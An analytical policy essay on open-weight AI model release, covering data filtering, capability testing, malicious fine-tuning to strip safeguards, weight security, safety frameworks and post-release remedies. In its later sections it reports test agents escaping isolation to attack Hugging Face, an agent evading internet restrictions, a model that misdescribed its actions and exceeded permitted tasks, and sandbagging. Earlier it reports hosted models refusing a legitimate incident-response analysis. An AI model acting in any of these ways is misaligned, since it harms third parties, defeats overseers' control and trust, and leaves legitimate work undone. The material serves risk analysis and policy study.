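OpenAI drew nearly the opposite conclusion from irreversibility. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its pre-release study of gpt-oss, explains that OpenAI gave more weight than usual to the harm a model adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible, because it could do so little once the model was public. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks and compared it with three Chinese open-weight models that had not been given this training. The comparison was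 biased against gpt-oss, since the other models might also have become more dangerous with the same training. But a developer that cannot correct a mistake has at least as much reason to care about total harm as about added harm.

A fixed limit on risk is less useful once another developer has pushed the risk above it, because forbidding equivalent releases then gives up their benefits and prevents little harm. The limit matters most for the first model to make a new capability available to everyone. Its developer can't point to an existing substitute, and should take into account that others will use its release as the baseline to justify their own. Even when a rival is only a few months behind, releasing first gives attackers the capability months earlier and leaves defenders less time to prepare.

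### Can some losses never be averaged?

All of these calculations weigh a large loss against its probability. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors reject this method for risks of irreversible ruin. They argue that an average outcome over many gambles means little to someone who cannot recover from a single loss.

Suppose a bet doubles a gambler's money 95% of the time and takes all of it the other 5%. If a hundred people each play once, about 95 of them double their money. But a person who stakes everything fifty times in a row has a 92% chance of ending with nothing. The average outcome is still enormous, because the few people who win all fifty bets win so much.

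Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should not take repeated risks of ruin, however good the odds look each time. They limit the argument to harms that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. They exclude nuclear accidents, for instance, because the damage stays fairly local.

Published weights resemble the risks this argument addresses because copies spread worldwide and developers keep releasing new models. But the argument applies fully only if a release could lead to something like human extinction. For a disaster that people survive and learn from, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, an expected-value calculation can reasonably represent the stakes as a large loss.

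Critics of strict precaution, including Sunstein, object that it can forbid too much. If the possible loss is infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. That reasoning would rule out releasing a model, but it would also rule out hosting or even training one, because a thief could steal it. The argument therefore cannot help a developer choose between these options.

Taleb and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that crossing a road risks one life, not everybody's, and that humanity's long survival is evidence against large risks from natural processes. Their principle therefore depends on a judgement about which disasters are plausible. They applied it to genetically modified crops, which they thought could cause ruin. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from the modified crops then on sale were less safe than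 other foods. That finding does not rule out a rare disaster, but it illustrates how hard it is to decide when the principle applies.

Repeated risks make ruin certain only if they do not shrink fast enough. If the first release has a 1% chance of causing ruin and each later release has half the chance of the one before, the total chance stays below 2% however many follow. A developer that takes the ruin argument seriously could therefore keep publishing models if it had good reason to think the risk was falling fast enough. That would be hard to show while each model is more capable than the last.

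### What can withholding destroy?

Keeping a model hosted also has downsides, and some are permanent. Patients may die waiting for a treatment that open weights would have helped researchers find sooner, although this loss is smaller if the researchers can do most of the work with hosted access. In the release example, waiting one period loses only the 4 units by which the value of open release exceeds that of hosting.

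That difference can matter in an emergency. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey recounts that the models refused because the material contained real attack commands, and that the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident cannot show how often such refusals happen. A developer could reduce the problem without releasing weights by giving identified response teams special access.

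Concentration of power is harder to limit in this way. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that withholding the most capable models could create "digital feudalism", in which everyone depends on a few companies for essential technology. A developer can publish a withheld model next year, but this may not undo the advantage the developer gained in the meantime. Competitors may have closed, customers may have built their businesses around the developer's service, and the developer may have enough political influence to block rule changes.

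In the release example, if waiting creates a 1% chance of an entrenched monopoly, a loss of 500 for society, the value of waiting falls by 5, to 10.92. This is still slightly better than releasing now, but if the chance is above about 1.2%, releasing now is better. One company's delay of a few months seems unlikely to carry a risk that large, though a permanent policy of withholding by all the leading companies might. This objection therefore counts more against closing models indefinitely than against waiting to test them.

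AI Frontiers also argues that governments should restrict open models only when they have reasonably confident evidence of serious harm. MIRI instead wants confidence that a model is safe before it is released. The economics of waiting supports neither rule in general, because weak evidence is a good reason to wait only if a test could soon improve it. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The later results for GLM-5.3 make that claim hard to defend for hacking, although the evidence on biological weapons is still thin.

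Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* proposes treating early harm as the signal to restrict open weights. It expects that AI will make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and that governments will restrict open weights quickly after the first serious incident. If so, campaigning for a ban now would waste political effort and give up the benefits of openness too early. In the release example, however, the warning is the first 50 of harm, which comes too late to prevent the other 450 because the weights are already out. A ban then could stop only the release of later models.

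The proposal therefore depends on capabilities rising in small steps, so that the first model to cause serious harm cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Hacking may provide early warning of this kind, since attacks are frequent and victims often notice them. But biological attacks are so rare that, as Astral Codex Ten concedes, there might be no attempts between a model that helps a little and one that helps enormously.

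## What gates stand before release, and how well do they work?

The first clear sign that a published model is dangerous may be an attack that uses it, so a developer has to look for danger while it still controls the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, test the model's capabilities, and offer it as a hosted model before publishing the weights. Throughout, it also has to protect the weights from theft.

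### Filtering and tamper resistance

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text it is trained on. If the developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training, someone who later strips out the model's refusals should get little information about that subject from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the unfiltered data for a baseline model and filtered versions of it for the others.

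The filter had two stages. First, a keyword search looked for terms taken from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Running it took less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase.

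The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but safe to publish. Many of these questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as the baseline.

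The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid a competing safeguard but did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

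This is good evidence that filtering makes an attack more expensive, but the attack in the experiment took only about 17 hours on two AI chips, or roughly $100 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. The attackers' text also amounted to less than 0.1% of the models' training text. The experiment does not show what someone with a thousand times the budget could do.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer to each question, the filtered models did well. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. They also added circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. This kept the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

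OpenAI got a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, because a model can still learn the subject from what remains.

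Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best on whole areas of science, and less well on narrow topics or general tendencies such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This is a serious gap, since the clearest evidence of dangerous ability in an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, concerns hacking.

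A developer can also train a finished model in ways meant to stop later fine-tuning from restoring a capability, but this has worked poorly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes one case in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough.

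The institute's researchers rate data filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit in which outsiders get full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it. The researchers call these ratings best guesses, and some of the institute's staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*.

### Capability thresholds and tests

After training a model, the developer tests what it can do. Many developers set capability thresholds beforehand, which describe abilities that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely, and commit to certain precautions if a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

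In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) lists three main ways to test for such abilities. Developers run automated sets of questions and tasks, ask experts to try to misuse the model, and compare people who have the model with people who don't, as Hong and colleagues did. Zhang argues that developers often don't say who they imagine the attacker to be. A test with novices could pass a model that is useless to them but very helpful to an experienced team.

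Failing to find a danger is also weaker evidence than finding one. A model that builds a working attack clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have had poor instructions or too little time, or may have deliberately underperformed, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. The framework recommends assuming a high estimate of the model's ability if testers cannot overcome sandbagging. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

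Several companies could not rule out that models they released in 2025 would help novices make biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded states develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon become impossible with current methods.

A developer that hosts its model can respond to an unclear result by adding filters and restricting access. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to either release a model that may be dangerous or withhold it, even though it may be harmless.

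### Testing a deliberately harmful version

Developers ordinarily test a model as they built it, but an attacker can change it. So before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made the most dangerous version it could to test.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1m to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model's general abilities did not decline. OpenAI then trained the model further on biology, with a web browser and both public and private data. It used one dataset to train gpt-oss to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. It also trained a separate version on hacking contests.

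The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. The biology version also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The hacking version was weaker than o3.

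According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither altered version reached the High threshold. OpenAI then released the weights.

This test comes closer than the others to measuring what someone could do with the weights, which is what matters for an open release. It probably overstates some dangers, because OpenAI used training methods and data that few attackers have, and because written biology tests seem to exaggerate how much a model helps in the laboratory. But it can also miss dangers, because OpenAI could use only the methods available in 2025.

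The result also didn't test whether OpenAI would withhold a model. The altered model was weaker than a hosted model OpenAI had already cleared, so the company had little reason to hold back gpt-oss. Anthropic later altered a copy of GLM-5.3 for much the same purpose, but the weights were already public, so its findings could not affect their release.

### Hosting the model first

A developer can learn more by hosting a model before releasing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute recommends widening access in stages and monitoring how people use the model at each stage.

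The evidence for what this reveals is mostly anecdotal. For example, Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a discovery would matter less for a model headed for open release, because the developer mainly needs to know what altered copies can do.

A developer can learn some of this before release by letting customers fine-tune the model on its own servers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that customers can use hosted fine-tuning to override a model's safeguards. These overrides are a problem for a company that never intends to release the weights, but one that is still deciding can learn from them, because it can inspect customers' fine-tuned models and shut them down.

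### Protecting the weights from theft

A thief can bypass every other gate. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at the American think tank RAND described five levels of security, according to the attackers each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
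| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The RAND team thought that reaching the fifth level would take years of further work and help from governments.

Developers have mostly aimed lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 editions, recommended security in line with RAND's level two for models that could help people make biological weapons, and level four for models that could largely automate AI research. The company may do better in practice, but level two would not reliably stop organised criminals. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the measures should stop most criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That puts them near level three.

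By August 2026, OpenAI had strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights while developing a model called Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell which attackers these measures would stop.

These defences are weakest against governments, which have the most money and skill to steal weights and would know how to use them. The models themselves are a newer concern. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model at its Critical level for hacking could help someone attack the company's own systems, presumably including those that protect its weights.

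### What have the companies promised?

Most large developers have published policies for using these gates. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared feature it lists is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the developer has suitable protections. The policies are mostly voluntary, and Zhang notes that nobody knows whether developers would follow them under commercial pressure.

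One of OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which risks to track closely is that the harm would be immediate or that no feasible measure could remedy it. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI kept the High threshold it uses for hosted models, but applied it to deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss.

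Under the framework's strictest rule, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in hacking. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Axios and AFP, OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September and two days later began offering it to selected customers as GPT-6 Astra, reserving its full hacking abilities for a small group.

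OpenAI may have had adequate safeguards by then. But it set the standard, judged whether it had met the standard and started the rollout in less than four weeks. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, such as those under the EU's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework still defines the company's own approach where that goes further than the law.

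In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, it had promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It now relies more on published reports about the risks of its models.

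Anthropic's argument has some merit, for the same reason that waiting does less good when a rival is about to publish. But the exception applies in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its main models, so for now the change mostly affects the models it trains and hosts.

Google DeepMind's framework ties security levels to dangerous abilities because the company treats the loss of weights as the loss of every safeguard attached to them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had its own test of whether harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI acknowledges drawing on Meta's criteria. Under Meta's framework, the company would not release a model it judged high-risk, and would stop developing one that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. These limits mattered more for Meta than for the other developers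 because it was then the best-known American publisher of open weights. Meta has since replaced the framework with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

### A framework for open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, assumes that the developer cannot restrict a model after release, whereas most company policies assume that it can. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It is voluntary and adapts a more general guide by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab.

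It mainly recommends setting lower thresholds for open-weight models, since an ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be unacceptable in a published one. Developers should assess the most harmful version that a well-resourced group could make, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. They should also consider who might use the model, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm.

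The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, and the developer can publish the model. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or limit access to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a developer learns after release that its model belongs in the red zone, it can no longer suspend the release and has to rely on other measures.

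The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because a staged release helps little unless the developer is prepared to stop it. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite GLM-5.3 as good practice because vetted partners tested it before the two-week delay ended. Z.ai is praising its own decision, and the framework does not specify what test result would have kept the weights private.

The framework also gives no numbers for its thresholds and leaves developers to make a holistic judgement. That judgement will be difficult where it depends on society's resilience. A country with good hospitals and well-maintained software might cope with a model that would do great damage elsewhere, but a developer can't publish weights for only the well-prepared countries. The sensible standard would be the resilience of the least prepared places where people could do serious harm.

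### A gate that held

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

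OpenAI's decision is evidence that a developer will hold back a valuable product because of a safety test. The company announced it just before its developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched a competing model.

But shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than withholding open weights would be. OpenAI planned to host the model, so it could have withdrawn it later. The faults would also have annoyed paying customers, which gave the company a commercial reason to fix them. And it lost relatively little by waiting, since it plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The case is therefore little evidence of what a developer would do with a model that customers liked and that only a few people would use to cause harm.

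### When a test does harm

Two months earlier, in July 2026, an OpenAI test caused the kind of incident it was meant to help prevent. The company was measuring how well its AI agents, models that act on their own with software tools, could hack. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

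The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The model involved was unreleased and, according to OpenAI, was not Astra. It had not yet reached a release decision, so no such decision could have prevented the harm.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said its own models had also breached real systems during tests, the Free Press Journal reported.

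Testing for dangerous abilities carries its own risk. Testers have to let a model attempt an attack to learn whether it can carry one out, and a more realistic test can do more damage if the model gets out. Fine-tuning a model for harm is risky too. OpenAI had to create the dangerous version of gpt-oss that it was worried about, and then keep it secret. A developer therefore needs adequate security before it starts such tests.

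Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that by August OpenAI was tightening its safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the test systems. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

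These changes added gates that the July test had lacked, but OpenAI needed more than one attempt to build them. In September, one of its agents got past internet restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. In both cases OpenAI still held the weights, so it could stop the work and rebuild its defences.

### Why do separate gates not add up?

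Suppose that 20 developers each consider releasing one dangerous model over several years, and that each developer's gate wrongly passes a dangerous model only 5% of the time. If the gates are independent, the chance that all 20 models are stopped is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

Nobody has measured how often real gates fail, so the 5% is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that one gate's mistake makes a mistake at the others neither more nor less likely. Other assumptions give different results:

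| Assumption | Chance that at least one is released | Average number released |
|---|---|---|
| Each gate misses 5%, independently | 64% | 1 |
| All 20 developers rely on one shared test that misses 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Nineteen gates miss 1%, one misses 50%, independently | 59% | 0.69 |
| Each model faces two independent checks that each miss 5% | 4.9% | 0.05 |

A shared test either catches all 20 models or misses all of them, but on average it lets through as many as 20 separate tests would. If the first release gives everyone the dangerous ability, the other 19 add little, so the shared test is much safer. If each model would add a different danger, the two arrangements are about equally bad.

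Real gates are probably somewhere in between. Many developers use the same public sets of questions, so a blind spot in those questions would affect several developers at once. But they differ widely in how thoroughly they test. In the third row, 19 gates are excellent but one careless developer's gate works only half the time, and together they barely improve on 20 fairly good gates.

Adding a second check to every model helps most, provided the two checks fail for different reasons, which is hard to achieve. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering and circuit breaking each covered some of the other's weaknesses, but an attacker who combined two attack methods defeated both.

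Company policies also connect the gates, because one developer's mistake can lead others to relax their standards. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Whether Anthropic pauses now also depends on its competitors.

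### The most optimistic developer decides

The calculation so far concerns 20 different models. A similar problem arises when several developers have the same dangerous ability and each must decide whether to publish it. If one publishes it, everyone has it, whatever the others decided.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

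This can happen even if no developer is reckless or selfish. Suppose that publishing would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate of the effect is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would mistakenly think the release beneficial about 16% of the time. When several developers could publish, the one with the largest error in favour of release determines the outcome. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one would publish is 58% with five developers and 97% with 20.

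More decision-makers also make a good release more likely. If publishing would do one unit of good, a single developer would wrongly withhold the model 16% of the time, but five developers would almost never all withhold it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a strong reason for caution only when a mistaken release would do much more harm than a mistaken delay, as it often would with weights.

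Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should lean towards what the group would decide, for example by sharing their evidence, taking a vote, or considering what the others' restraint implies. A developer whose four closest rivals have declined to publish a similar model should wonder whether they know something it doesn't.

This inference is weaker in AI than in their example. A rival that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private even if it thinks they are harmless, so its decision to withhold them is little evidence of danger. Developers would learn more from each other's test results than from their release decisions.

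Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish findings that could help someone build an atomic bomb. Some American researchers held back their results until Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its own. A year later, American physicists set up a committee to review papers on nuclear fission before journals printed them, which worked much better but not perfectly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

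## What can still be done once weights are out?

Once a dangerous model's weights are released, nobody can get all the copies back. Governments and companies can still make the copies harder to find and run. They can also protect likely targets, for example by fixing security flaws that a hacking model could exploit. These defences can work even against someone who already has the file, which is important because restrictions on copies mostly affect people who obey the law.

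### Taking down copies

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. If a site deletes a model, people who don't already have it must look elsewhere and may have to trust a stranger's copy.

A takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so it helps most in the first hours, for example after an accidental upload. At the average rate for gpt-oss-120b, a model would have about 4,000 downloads after an hour and 100,000 after a day, and anyone who had downloaded it could upload it again. In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model from Hugging Face. Other users soon uploaded copies to the same site, as the licence allowed.

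Websites that host models also have to decide which ones to remove. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". These would be easy to find and delete because their uploaders label them. But some have legitimate uses, and if the site banned the word, uploaders could choose another.

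### Cloud companies and commercial users

Cloud companies have some influence over the use of released models, because someone who wants to run a large model but has no suitable server can rent one. Many of these companies run popular open-weight models themselves and sell access. They can drop a model or screen requests to it, much as the developer can on its own service. A company that only rents out machines usually can't see which program a customer is running, but it can ask customers to identify themselves and close the accounts of those who break its rules.

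A lot of ordinary use passes through such companies. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. A government could interrupt much of a model's everyday use within days by acting against a few services like this one.

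Lawfare describes political pressure in the United States to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

This pressure, like corrections to a released model, mostly reaches people who were unlikely to do harm. A criminal group could run a banned model on its own server or through a stolen cloud account. Pressure on cloud companies is more useful against attacks that need thousands of AI chips at once, because few criminals own that many and a large order is easier to notice.

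Governments could also try to draw users towards safer models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet performance and safety standards. He argues that if the United States banned open-weight models instead, Chinese ones would spread everywhere else. His plan could change which models businesses adopt, but it would do little about an attacker who prefers GLM-5.3 because its safeguards are weak.

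### Export controls

Export controls stopped Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because the government could send its order to the one company that controlled access. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire described the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. Such a letter would be useless for weights that thousands of people already hold.

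American export rules also generally exempt published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models. *The open-weight paradox* notes that the rule excluded publicly released weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, so each more capable open release would have narrowed the rule. McGuire said the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models.

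The US government has tried to use export controls on a published file before. In May 2013, an American group called Defense Distributed posted designs for a 3D-printable plastic gun online. The State Department told the group to take them down while officials considered whether it had broken arms export rules. The group complied after about two days, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed available on file-sharing sites.

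Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. AI chips are an obvious one because customs officers can stop physical goods. Restricting chips would limit how many people can run or fine-tune the largest models, but it would have less effect on the use of small models and none on people who already have enough hardware. Just Security points out that controls aimed at foreigners also don't address misuse at home, and that a model would no longer be open in any meaningful sense if developers had to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it.

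The other chokepoint comes before publication, and for the leading open-weight models it is mostly in China. In July 2026, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. A formal proposal for new export controls followed in October. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the ability to stop the flow of open models but does not intend to use it yet. Such a rule could prevent the release of GLM-5.3's successor, but it could not recover the GLM-5.3 weights that are already public.

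### Can a law order a recall?

The EU's AI Act appears to give the European Commission the power to recall a model. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold talks with the provider and bind the provider to any commitments made there. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

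The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means stopping a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. By analogy, a developer that had already published a model's weights could delete its download pages, close its hosted service and ask other websites to remove their copies.

Recall means getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. No developer can do this with every copy of a file, but the definition covers "any measure aiming to achieve" those results. A developer that made a serious effort might satisfy the law while most copies kept running. Nobody appears to have tested this reading in court. National authorities can also order companies in the EU to stop selling products built on a dangerous model, which is likely to affect commercial use more than a request to the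 developer would.

California's legislature addressed the same problem more openly in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers feared that they would have to switch off copies on other people's computers, so the bill's sponsor narrowed the requirement. The final text applied it only to training and to models and altered versions "controlled by a developer".

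Under that definition, a company that hosted its model would have needed a working off switch, while one that had published its weights could have complied by turning off its own servers. A developer could meet this requirement, but it would have protected people least from the models that are hardest to control. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53, has no shutdown duty.

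American courts might also limit what a government can order. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends that any licensing scheme include speech protections in case they do.

Laws can apply to the people who hold a model as well as to its developer. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to create sexual images of children, with a sentence of up to five years. Such a law gives holders a reason to delete their copies and lets the police act before someone uses them. But the police have to find out who has a copy, and a possession ban suits tools with no legitimate purpose better than a general model such as GLM-5.3.

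### EternalBlue

Better defences can reduce the harm even while copies of the weights remain in circulation. The closest precedent is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The US National Security Agency had reportedly used it for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft published a software update to fix the flaw a month before the group released the tool.

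| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers release EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and estimates of the damage run as high as $4bn. In England, hospitals and doctors' surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government put the health service's costs at £92m. In March and April, officials had told hospitals to install the patch. The spread slowed within a day because a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the program checked before running, without knowing that this would stop it.

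NotPetya destroyed data and did far more damage, which a White House assessment put at more than $10bn. It entered many companies through a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a network, it used EternalBlue to reach unpatched computers and stolen passwords to reach patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its machines could still lose most of them.

Like released model weights, the EternalBlue exploit could not be recalled after it leaked, but one patch closed the flaw it relied on. Defenders had that patch 59 days before the first large attack, and the damage came mostly from delays in installing it. A hacking model is a harder problem because it can look for new flaws after people have fixed the old ones.

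### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, reports that the company announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale. Instead, it offered selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did.

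About 50 organisations took part at first. They had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In its May update, quoted in skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that this scan had found 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them high or critical.

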